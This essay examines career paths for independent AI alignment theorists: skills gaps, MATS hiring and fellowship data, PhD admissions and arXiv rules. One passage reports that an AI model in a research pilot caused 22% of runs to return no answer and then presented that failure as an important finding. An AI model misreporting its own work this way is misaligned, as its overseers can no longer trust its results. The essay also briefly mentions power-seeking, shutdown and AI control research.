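The team most clearly learned how alignment proposals fail. Barnett could now explain why a proposal would fail, at least on Soares's view of the problem, and doubted that anyone could learn this from MIRI's published work alone. Kwa named two difficulties that had defeated a number of proposals: an agent may reason about its own thinking and change it, or its concepts may shift until its goal no longer means what its designers intended.

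They also got better at precise argument and mathematical modelling. Gillen found that a flaw usually looked small and easy to patch until there was a tiny, fully specified version of the problem to test the patch on. The hard part was making the model simple enough to work through on paper while keeping the intuition it was supposed to capture. Xu similarly advises theorists to define a "dog" as, say, a string of 1,000 bits in which the first 50 are all 1, instead of talking about pictures of dogs.

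Because their funding depends on writing, independent theorists generally get more practice at it than Hebbar's team did. *A model of research skill* treats research writing as a separate skill because the writer has to be unusually precise and convey intuitions they may never have put into words. Years of forum posts are good practice for this, though someone who has written only for LessWrong may assume too much of other readers.

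Machine learning engineering is the most obvious missing skill. After a year at MIRI, Kwa reported not having "much actual machine learning experience". The team wrote some code, including a standard algorithm for solving logic problems that they built from scratch. But Gillen's models were mostly sketches that they could have programmed and didn't.

Theorists also get little practice at designing experiments. An experimenter has to ask what else could have produced a result and find tests that rule out those other explanations. Theorists do something similar when they look for counterexamples, but they can specify a toy case completely, so they never have to worry about a bug in the data or a model that picked up on the wrong cue.

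None of the members describes working for long in a large shared codebase, where people review each other's code and keep it running. They also had little chance to learn project management. Kwa said that nobody gave them defined pieces of a larger project, and that they had to find part of the problem and solve it from scratch. Someone doing this learns to tolerate uncertainty, but gets little practice at dividing up work, estimating how long it will take, or delivering it to someone who is waiting for it.

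### What can be learned in weeks, and what takes years

A theorist who can already program can probably learn the basics of machine learning engineering in a few months. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes managing MIRI-funded grants for three months' study of machine learning, meant to ease the move into AI safety. The grants show that MIRI thought three months of study was worth funding, but not how many grantees then found jobs. Learning is probably faster now. When Robert Wiblin asked in July 2025 how much language models helped junior people get up to speed, compared with four years earlier, Nanda replied "Oh, so much". AI coding agents have also reduced how much code a newcomer has to write by hand.

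Basic experimental skills also come fairly quickly, because feedback arrives within days. People interviewed for *A model of research skill* said that many junior researchers learn to distrust their own results after a single round of peer review, or do so from the start. But the piece warns that researchers often need more suspicion than they expect, even when they expect to need a lot. Someone could learn to run an experiment in a month and still misread the results for some time afterwards.

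There is less evidence on shared codebases and project management. A theorist can't practise either alone, but could join a project that somebody else leads. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah recommends this in *Research Taste Exercises* for people who spend too long looking for the perfect problem, since it gives them hands-on experience without a long commitment. A few months on a team would probably be enough to learn to work in its codebase, because colleagues comment on code constantly. Learning to run a project must take longer, because each project gives only one chance to see whether the plan was good.

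Research taste takes years to develop, and *A model of research skill* names it as the slowest skill to build and the main reason senior researchers outperform junior ones. Kwa advised anyone considering a similar position to have a few years of research experience first. Nanda warns that taste often transfers poorly between fields and can bring bad habits, so a theorist with good taste can't count on keeping it after a move. A theorist who takes up experiments after five years of conceptual work may well be a beginner again at choosing projects, though still very good at spotting a muddled argument.

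### Theory, or the way people do it?

Theoretical work can avoid much of what went wrong for Hebbar's team. Xu's method, which came out of long conversations with the theorist Paul Christiano, is to propose an algorithm, look for a case where it fails, and use the failure to improve the next proposal. Xu would start to worry after about three days on a single step, and expects to be able to point to concrete progress over days and weeks.

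One of Xu's toy cases shows how quickly a theorist can find a problem, without waiting six weeks for a mentor. Two cameras watch a diamond, and each one shows a diamond if it is really there or if someone has hacked that camera. The theorist wants a rule that looks at an AI system's model of the scene and reports whether the diamond is there. If a single hack fools both cameras, the diamond and the hack play the same part in the model, since either alone makes both cameras show a diamond. No rule that uses only this structure can distinguish them, so the theorist knows that the toy case has left out something important about real cameras.

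But a counterexample can only show that a proposal fails in the toy case, not that the toy case resembles any AI system people will build. Xu accepts that the lack of good real-world feedback makes theory harder than experimental work. That difficulty is inherent to theory, and so is the lack of engineering practice, since even a theorist with an excellent supervisor will not learn to train models by proving theorems.

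A good supervisor helps a great deal with the rest. *A model of research skill* describes how its author got stuck several times on the mathematics of a master's thesis. An hour with a doctoral student produced more progress than several hours alone, and a professor then found something that worked in fifteen minutes. The piece also estimates that a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, while a large machine learning experiment might take a month to test one. It suggests that mentoring may therefore be most valuable where other feedback is worst, in which case theorists would be among those who benefit most.

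Kwa did not think the team would have done better without Soares. Understanding how Soares thought was the whole point of the project, and without that they would have been like any other junior researchers working on a very hard problem. Independent theorists are usually in that position. They don't have a mentor even one week in six, or five teammates to notice that an agent can't plan to gather evidence. Like people who do experiments alone, they also miss out on shared code and project management.

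Researchers also have to judge when to give up on a problem. After talking to dozens of people at a large machine learning conference, Kwa got the impression that the average author there would abandon a problem this opaque for something that would yield a paper. Raemon, one of the two interviewers, worried that people who do this in alignment end up on work that mostly makes AI more capable. Still, someone who switches to tractable problems finishes more projects and so gets more practice at every stage of research. Kwa decided to look for projects with better feedback and for collaborators with a doctorate in a computing field or two papers at top conferences. Kwa went on to do interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, according to the METR staff profile *Thomas Kwa*.

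## What do AI safety employers look for, and how does a theorist's record compare?

Kwa reached METR through MATS, which is also the source of much of the public evidence about what AI safety employers want. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The interviewees spoke anonymously for between 30 minutes and two hours, and MATS reported what it took to be the consensus. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman held another 23 interviews for MATS, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He alone conducted and analysed these interviews and wrote the report, which MATS called a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

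Both rounds record what employers said they wanted, which may differ from whom they hire. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it trains researchers for many of the same employers. This gives it good access, but may also incline it to see hiring problems as training problems. Little other evidence is available to check its findings. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of published work on hiring in the field, agrees with MATS on most points but relies on MATS for most of its sections.

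The MATS findings are also limited because they came only from existing organisations. A commenter on the 2024 findings said that asking these organisations how many people with new ideas they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This limit matters less to a theorist who wants a job than to one who wants to found an institute.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

After the 2024 interviews, MATS sorted AI safety researchers into three types. One type, the Connector, creates new research directions by linking theory to experiments. A Connector might spend a week reading papers, arguing with colleagues about whether a danger is realistic, and working out which experiment would change their minds.

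Iterators run experiments within a research direction that someone else may have chosen. An Iterator might start a training run on Monday, trace a surprising result to a bug on Tuesday, and have results from four more versions by Friday.

Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute to it but spend most of the week working with people and planning. They meet researchers individually, find out why projects are late, and explain the results to funders. Those in governance do something closer to advocacy, writing memos and briefing officials who may disagree with them.

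Many conceptual theorists would only partly fit MATS's description of a Connector. MATS gave Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Alex Turner as examples, and added that most Connectors know how to design and run experiments. Someone who has written about idealised agents since college and has never trained a model has the conceptual skills but not the technical ones. MATS also believed there were few openings for theoretical work that had little to do with current AI methods.

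The first round produced this ranking of demand:

| Who was hiring or funding in 2024 | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

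Connectors appear only in the last row, which MATS partly inferred. The funders had said they would rather see more proposals within a few promising directions than many speculative new ones. Universities also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than companies and small organisations did.

Small organisations had little use for Connectors because most had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test them. One interviewer said many people asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. When MATS asked whether an organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had weaker ones. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

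Nearly every role at the companies also required very strong software skills, because new staff have to find their way around an enormous codebase. The theorists on Hebbar's team got almost no practice at this.

In late 2025, employers still mainly wanted Iterators, and they wanted more Amplifiers than before. A MATS team member commented that some companies had begun to look for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste.

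### Why employers trust someone who has worked with the candidate

The second round of interviews focused more on a shortage of supervisors. An organisation may have the money for ten more researchers but only one senior person with time to guide them, and the guidance gets worse as that person takes on more people. If a senior researcher can supervise four juniors well, a junior who needs twice the expected attention takes up half of that researcher's supervising time, so an organisation that makes a bad hire loses much more than the salary.

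Employers respond by looking for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own questions and contribute from the start. The people Teichman interviewed thought the best evidence of this was having worked with the candidate, followed by a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they already trusted. They learned less from degrees, job interviews and even publications.

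A paper shows that a project ended well, but a colleague who worked alongside the candidate also knows how long it took, how much of the thinking came from a supervisor, and what the candidate did when the first three attempts failed. The employer also has to trust that colleague's praise. One interviewee dismissed ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant", whereas a known AI safety researcher who has supervised a dozen people can say where the candidate ranks among them.

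Applications to MATS follow the same pattern. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, from an unsigned set of 2026 analyses, covers 2,203 applicants to that year's summer programme. Mentors "ranked" applicants by putting them on a list of people they would consider taking. They ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The rate was 11.3% for applicants with a referee in academic machine learning and 4.4% for those with one from an industry outside AI.

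Some of the difference must come from the applicants themselves, since people with a referee at a safety organisation have often already done safety research. Among applicants who reached the last stage of the empirical track, reference details alone were a fairly weak predictor of whether mentors ranked them. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, a model using only these details would identify the ranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

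All of this puts a theorist who has worked alone at a disadvantage. Their most willing referees may be people who commented on their forum posts, or a fund manager who read two of their grant applications. Such referees can say that the ideas are good, which was enough to help Vanessa Kosoy win a grant from the LTFF, but they don't know whether the theorist would finish a project on time or respond well when a teammate found a mistake in it. Even Soares only occasionally saw the members of Hebbar's team at work.

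Independent researchers do have practice at working without supervision, which employers say they want. The people Teichman interviewed complained that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only with a mentor close by. Three years of self-directed work should be better evidence. But Kwa's team also worked unsupervised most of the time and chose several directions that led nowhere, so an employer needs some reason to think a particular theorist's choices were good, and finished work helps more with this than a long list of interests.

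A theorist's ability also takes an unusually long time to assess. In the 2024 interviews, most people trusted extended conversation with several experts, usually over some weeks, to identify a good Connector. Few thought that a coding test or a measure of general intelligence would be enough. Theorists therefore need more of a senior researcher's time than other candidates do, and the organisations they apply to have very little of it.

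To get around this, some employers suggested in 2025 a four-week work trial used only for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. That would help people who have no suitable referee, but a theorist on trial at an experimental organisation would spend it doing the kind of work they are worst at.

### Competing with other fellows

People without a reference usually get one through a fellowship with a mentor. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 21 of the 123 respondents credited their mentor's reference for some of the programme's effect on their careers. More mentioned better research or technical skills (32), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The survey was voluntary, so alumni who felt they had benefited probably replied more often.

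Fellowships are hard to get into. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from research that was then unpublished. By its own account, MATS accepts about 4% to 7%, down from a third in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone. Decisions at different fellowships aren't independent, because the programmes look for similar things, so strong candidates get several offers and many others get none. If the decisions were independent, someone with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have roughly a one in four chance of getting into at least one.

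Even so, a rejection is only weak evidence of a person's ability. Some programmes receive thousands of applications, and their reviewers have very little time for each. A candidate who suits one programme may not suit another that looks almost identical. Many fellowships also leave places unfilled, so a lack of places can't explain every rejection.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026 alone, though this figure doesn't measure how many will then find jobs in the field. Theorists compete with these fellows, who have recently worked with a mentor, usually on a project that produced work they can show. Employers may see a theorist as the riskier hire, even one who knows far more than most fellows about why alignment is hard.

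Theorists can apply to MATS through a separate theory track instead of competing as engineers. The track covers agent foundations, formal models of trust and agency, the theory of how neural networks represent things, and AI welfare. MATS looks for applicants who have mathematical maturity, can direct their own work, and write clearly about abstract ideas. An applicant's background matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work, ideally in writing that the reviewers can read. Forum posts that contain results can therefore help a great deal.

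One mentor in agent foundations says how well a person matches is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, so someone with a fair amount of both is a better match than someone with a lot of one and almost none of the other. The mentor plans to meet each fellow for an hour a week and the whole group for another two hours, close to what Kwa had wanted from Soares. Fellows are expected to produce a paper, a report or a formal result by the end of the ten weeks, though MATS accepts that theorists will often need longer to refine it.

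Competition for theory places was still fierce in summer 2026. The figures in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, from the same unsigned set, show how the two tracks differed:

| Track ticked by the applicant | Applied | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 75 (10.9%) | 36 (5.2%) |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 (8.7%) | 107 (6.4%) |

Mentors ranked a larger share of the applicants who selected theory, but fewer than half of those ranked got an offer, compared with almost three quarters on the empirical track. The most likely explanation is that there were fewer places for theorists. However, applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 36 may have joined an experimental project.

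The empirical track is the largest, and MATS describes it as the most common way into technical safety research. It is for people who work mainly through machine learning engineering. Seniority and formal education matter less there than in the other tracks, which helps a theorist without a research degree. But applicants must still be able to design experiments on models and run them quickly.

Strength in mathematics can help even there. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares the applicants whom different groups of mentors ranked. In the eight interpretability streams, where fellows study the inside of neural networks, an applicant's mathematics score predicted a ranking better than their research skills did, and far better than their machine learning engineering. In streams on AI control and oversight, which deal with managing systems people can't fully trust, software engineering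 and soft skills mattered most. These patterns are rough, since the interpretability mentors ranked only 41 people. Those people had already passed a screen that counted engineering, so the weakest engineers may never have reached the mentors.

A coding test may have kept out some people who would have done well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a summary of the whole set of analyses, found that across three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. The scores may have failed to predict ratings partly because few people with low scores got in, which left little to compare. The summary recommends giving the test less weight.

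### The shortage of research managers

Research managers may be the hardest staff for AI safety employers to hire, and perhaps few theorists apply for the job. Research managers help other researchers plan their work, notice when someone is stuck, and reduce senior scientists' workload. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* names them as particularly hard to find among senior research staff.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave the same view to the careers nonprofit for its article *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. Kidd thought the shortage came partly from the job needing a mix of management experience, people skills and some familiarity with safety research. Most people who care about AI safety would also rather do research than manage it, which adds to the shortage. A research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and people who have managed projects or coached executives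 can be very good at the job.

A member of the MATS team estimated that each manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators. A commenter who worked on interpretability at Anthropic said their team considered management its most important open role in 2024 and had found it hard to fill.

Theorists with years of experience are familiar with safety research and with how a project can go wrong before anyone writes code, but they usually haven't gained management experience from that work. A former engineer who once led a team might be a strong candidate, but someone who has worked alone since college has no more management experience than most new graduates.

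Strong opinions can be a disadvantage too. Several people at growing organisations told MATS in 2024 that candidates with research vision seemed unwilling to compromise, so they looked first for people who worked well with others and knew something about AI safety. A theorist who has spent years arguing that most alignment research misses the point would have to convince such an employer that they could help others do that research.

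### Will AI agents make conceptual people more valuable?

Demand for theorists may change as AI does more of the research. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would handle more of the daily work of running experiments. Over two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans. On this view, someone who is good at judging research questions will be able to direct many AI agents instead of relying on a team of Iterators.

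Recent tests support part of the argument. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script. Those with the newer of two AI models took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single engineering task, but Iterators spend most of their time on that kind of task.

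Models are weaker at judgement. The research group Epoch AI gives them tasks from its own staff's work and judges the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in the November round met that standard, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These are weaknesses of research taste, so people who have it are still needed for now.

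The details are less encouraging for theorists. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that would work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. If AI can already supply plausible directions, the scarce skill is turning a direction into a sound experiment and spotting mistakes like this in the results. An experienced experimenter would do this faster than someone who had only worked on theory.

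An October test from the same group points the other way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Suggesting a promising-looking direction is evidently much easier than having an idea that works, and employers would still pay for ideas that work. But here too the models' ideas had to work in an experiment, and few theorists can point to ideas of their own that have done so.

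AI coding agents help a theorist run experiments more if the theorist can judge the code they produce. According to the 2025 interviews, senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they could see when code was poorly designed and explain what was wrong. Juniors tended to accept such code, and someone later had to rewrite it. A theorist with no engineering experience would start in the same position as the juniors, while AI does more and more of the simple work that juniors used to learn from.

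AI's skill at mathematics is a more direct threat to theorists. AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software. A theorist whose main strength is proving theorems about problems other people have stated can't assume that this skill is safer from automation than an engineer's.

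Much of the work in conceptual theory comes before there is a theorem to prove. Soares and colleagues needed only fairly simple mathematics to work out the agent's incentives in their model of the shutdown button. Choosing the model and its requirements was harder. As AI improves at mathematics, such choices may become more valuable, because a good definition could lead to dozens of theorems within days. Theorists could also learn within days that a definition leads nowhere, which would give them some of the fast feedback they have lacked.

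Researchers are trying to automate this kind of thinking too. One stream on the MATS theory track aims to make models better at conceptual tasks, whose answers are hard to check but on which people still seem to make progress by arguing. Its mentors expect AI companies' ordinary training to help little with such tasks, because the companies concentrate on skills like coding. If they are right, humans may keep doing conceptual work for longer than they keep writing proofs, though the stream aims to shorten that time.

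A theorist with research taste still has to convince an employer of it. Many of MATS's empirical mentors in summer 2026 used a written test in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took it. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. The results had almost no correlation with applicants' scores for experience and skills, so the test might seem to suit someone with good judgement and a thin CV.

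But 24 applicants were marked as having cheated with AI tools, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Some of them might have done well without help. Still, employers can no longer be confident that an applicant did the thinking behind an excellent written analysis, a new forum post or an elegant proof. Theorists who published good work before AI could write it have an advantage, because the dates on their posts are some evidence that the ideas were their own.

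The employers' forecast also has weaknesses. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent trend. When a reader asked how well the first report had held up, a member of the MATS team replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. Demand for Connectors would also be growing from a very low level. If an organisation that wanted 50 Iterators and two Connectors came to want six Connectors, demand for them would triple, but there would still be very few posts, and most would probably go to people with a record of successful research directions.

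The two-year forecast also runs to late 2027, and someone on six-month grants would need several renewals to get there. Until then, that person is applying to employers who mostly want Iterators and Amplifiers, and who would like to hear from someone who has worked with the applicant.

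## Can a theorist without papers or a research degree move into academia?

A doctorate could give an independent theorist a supervisor, colleagues, several years of funding and a degree that any employer recognises. Universities don't usually insist that applicants have published papers. But applicants collect most of the evidence for their application while they are at university, so a theorist who left with a bachelor's degree will probably have added little to it since.

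### What an application asks for

PhD admissions vary by country. In the US, a committee of professors usually reads each applicant's grades, a statement of research interests and about three letters of recommendation. British departments tend to also want a research proposal and a supervisor who has agreed to take the applicant. In much of continental Europe, a professor advertises a paid post and hires someone with a master's degree, a requirement that excludes many theorists.

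A strong mathematics transcript from 2021 will still help in 2027, but three years of private study won't improve a weak one.

Recommendation letters are probably the hardest part of applying. Committees want to hear from academics who have supervised the applicant's research and can compare the applicant with earlier students. A theorist's old lecturers may remember little beyond an exam mark, and the people who know the recent work are mostly forum commenters and grantmakers. AI safety employers would rather hear from a known safety researcher than a professor, so a referee who helps with one kind of application may not help much with the other.

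Papers are optional in principle, but applicants to good machine learning departments often have some, and those without them look weaker. Philosophy departments usually ask for a writing sample instead, which suits someone who has spent years writing careful arguments.

Finally, a professor has to be willing to supervise the student. Few professors work on agent foundations, and an email from an unknown theorist takes effort to assess. Even theorists find assessing strangers a burden. Alex Altair told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that vetting applicants to a new research team was much easier if they already knew each other, and that a stranger was "literally a random person from the internet".

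Richard Ngo moved from AI safety work into a doctorate with the help of conceptual writing. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Ngo up to $150,000 for a three-year PhD at Cambridge on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of general AI. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, thought Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* was the best explanation she knew of why such AI might threaten humanity's existence. But Ngo also had a bachelor's degree in computer science and philosophy from Oxford, a master's with distinction from Cambridge, and a job as a research engineer at DeepMind, a combination few independent theorists have.

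The fund's regular round that November included $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, whose record included dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum. A university would have found it much harder to judge her by those.

A master's degree is the usual way to strengthen a weak application, since it provides new grades, a thesis and a supervisor who can write a recommendation letter. It takes a year or two, and students often have to pay tuition.

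Application deadlines are also a problem, because most American departments stop accepting applications in December or early January for the following autumn. If a theorist's grant ends in June 2027 and the funder turns down a renewal that month, the next deadline is in December and the program begins in autumn 2028, more than a year after the money runs out. A theorist with little saved therefore has to apply before knowing whether the grant will continue. Ngo had missed the deadline for university funding and, without the LTFF's money, would have had to wait another year.

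### How academics read forum posts

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. The subject has since become fashionable in computer science departments. This makes a theorist's interests easier to explain but also means more competition, and Saphra said academia is "not hurting for students".

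LessWrong's reputation is another obstacle. Krueger wrote on the forum that some of its claims, such as that AI systems will be rational agents, made its members seem uninformed and overconfident to established researchers. Agent foundations researchers often start with an idealised rational agent and work out what follows. A professor who sees this as a naive prediction about real systems may stop reading before reaching the results.

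Some academics also complain that newcomers rediscover old results. Researchers in natural language processing made this complaint to the publication Transformer about trainees in interpretability, an experimental field, but theorists who learned mostly from forum posts run the same risk. A post that cites only other posts will look uninformed to a professor, even if its argument is new.

Krueger and Saphra know the safety field well, so they may judge forum work more favorably than the average committee member would. Neither described an admissions decision. A link to a forum profile probably won't be enough to get an applicant admitted, though a particular post might persuade a professor who already works on the problem it addresses.

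Theorists could avoid some of this by publishing in academic venues, but many choose not to. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why, they tended to give three reasons: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. Those are sensible reasons for someone with a secure job in the field, but poor ones for someone who may need a stranger to assess their work two years later.

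### Which theory becomes papers?

The easiest work to turn into an academic paper is a theorem about a model that an academic field already uses. In 2019 Alexander Turner argued on the forums that a wide range of goals would lead an AI system to seek power. Two years later, he and four co-authors published a mathematical version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

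In a simple example, an agent can turn left, towards one exit, or right, towards three. If each exit's reward is set at random in the same way, an agent that always picks the best exit turns right under three quarters of the possible goals, because three of the four exits are on the right. Turning right keeps more options open, which is roughly what Turner meant by power. The paper generalised this to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Reviewers already knew the model, so they could check the theorem without first accepting a new view of agency.

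Kosoy's work took longer. In 2020, Alexander Appel and Kosoy began posting a theory of learning for agents that can't sum up their uncertainty in a single probability distribution. In 2025 they published a paper from this work at the Conference on Learning Theory, with proofs about how much such an agent loses compared with the best it could have done. Learning theorists have studied such losses for decades, which gave the work an audience outside alignment.

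Philosophy journals are the other main outlet. In 2020, Nate Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It defends a decision theory that grew out of years of discussion on LessWrong, using puzzles that philosophers were already debating. Elliott Thornley posted work on the shutdown problem to the forums in 2023 and published it in *Philosophical Studies* the following year.

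These examples were picked because they succeeded, and most of the people involved had academic help. Turner was a doctoral student whose supervisor was a co-author, Levinstein was an academic philosopher, and Thornley had a doctorate. An independent theorist can get similar help by finding an academic co-author, who would know the literature and could later write one of the recommendation letters the theorist lacks.

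Other kinds of theory are much harder to turn into publications. A new framework with its own vocabulary has no obvious reviewers, and other theorists may learn a lot from a list of failed proposals even if it contains no result that a conference would accept. Even the corrigibility paper, which theorists still discuss more than a decade later, was published at a conference workshop, and workshop papers generally count for less than papers in the main programme.

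### Getting onto arXiv, and borrowing an affiliation

Most machine learning researchers post papers to arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review or instead of it. For a theorist without a university affiliation, posting there is the easiest way to make forum work look like research, though it has become harder in 2026.

Until January, first-time authors with a university or research institute email address could usually submit to arXiv without further checks. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. The endorser has to know them or see the paper, and checks only that it is suitable for the subject. The rule removed an advantage for affiliated authors, though doctoral students can still ask their supervisors for an endorsement. A theorist with forum contacts may also find an endorser, because many alignment researchers have papers on arXiv.

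Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Rejected papers count towards the limit but papers submitted by a co-author don't, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians.

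A limit of two submissions a month is ample for a theorist, who may need years to produce one paper. The bigger worry is the rise in submissions that led to the limit, which has continued. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) gives a record 42,152 submissions for October. An unreviewed paper by an unknown author is weaker evidence of ability when AI can help anyone produce one, so peer review probably matters more to an outsider than it did in 2021.

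Conceptual essays are also harder to post on arXiv, whose computer science section now expects review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere, as the news site The Decoder reported. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so a theorist should still be able to post a proof about a shutdown button directly. An essay on why the field has misunderstood the problem may need to be accepted by a journal first.

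Some independent researchers join a virtual institute, an organisation without a campus that gives scholars an affiliation. The Ronin Institute, founded in the US in 2012, was an early example. Members can list the institute on their papers, which can stop an editor from wondering who they are. Such institutes sometimes also administer grants, so members can apply for money that funders won't pay to individuals.

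A virtual institute normally pays no salary, awards no doctorate and provides no supervisor. An admissions committee will learn little from the affiliation, because it doesn't show how the theorist's research compares with other people's. A theorist with an institute email address still needs an endorsement to submit a first paper to arXiv. A single professor who has worked through a proof with them is more useful for entering academia.

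### Graduate school or independence?

Funders and applicants have disagreed about how risky independent research is. In the comments under *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (Jonas_, 2021), for example, a critic said the LTFF was too sceptical of independent researchers, and pointed to an analyst's small sample in which they had done better than organisations. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, denied being sceptical in general, but said that independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people and could waste a lot of their potential.

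The critic replied that graduate school could do the same for five to ten times as long. On that reasoning, a fund that worried about independent grants should worry five to ten times as much about paying for PhDs. The critic also linked to research on graduate students' mental health and argued that by helping students, the LTFF was signalling that graduate school was the normal path.

Habryka was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, and believed the fund had paid for far fewer people to do it. But he didn't accept that risk rises in proportion to time, because many people leave a PhD that doesn't suit them. The critic conceded the point and suggested telling grantees that they could also stop early and return the remaining money. Habryka thought the fund had done so a few times.

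So the comparison depends on whether people leave. A student who gives up after a year has lost about as much time as someone with two failed six-month grants. American programmes often award a master's degree to students who leave partway through, while a lapsed grant leaves no such credential. The critic was thinking of a student who stays for five unhappy years out of embarrassment.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany. Before starting, the author had decided to reconsider partway through, and by then was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work mattered. The author argues against doing a PhD by default on the grounds that most papers change nothing, that students work alone for months without encouragement, and that three to seven years is a long commitment if powerful AI may arrive soon. The author also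 thinks that AI employers care about good work rather than degrees, and notes that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

Some of this applies less to theorists. University researchers often can't afford the computing power for experiments on the largest models, but a theorist hardly needs it. The author complains that a student may see a supervisor only once a week, but Thomas Kwa wanted a weekly meeting at MIRI and didn't get one. The team leaders without graduate degrees succeeded because they had experimental results that outsiders could examine, which an unpublished theorist doesn't have.

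The essay does recommend a PhD to people who want the freedom to develop research taste, or who have tried and failed to get a job in AI safety. It suggests that reasonably good programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations, and calls independent research "a very risky path" on which most people struggle. A commenter went further, advising anyone who wants to do research to take a PhD place if they can get one, on the grounds that it is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate and that they can still attend fellowships during it.

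For a theorist living from one small grant to the next, the commenter has the better argument. Doctoral stipends are low. Transformer put the average computer science stipend at about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, and the LTFF once granted up to $40,000 to a doctoral student who couldn't afford a new laptop. But a multi-year stipend removes most of the grant renewals that make independent work so precarious.

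### Is mathematics still a safe fallback?

Many early-career mathematicians have become less sure of the university career that a mathematical theorist might once have counted on if alignment didn't work out. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026), three doctoral students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics from almost 60 institutions and at least five countries. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. About 9% had become more likely to stay, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

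That question measured only whether people had become less sure of staying, so someone who went from 95% sure to 90% gave the same answer as someone who went from 60% to 10%. The survey was also voluntary, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so people may have become more worried since.

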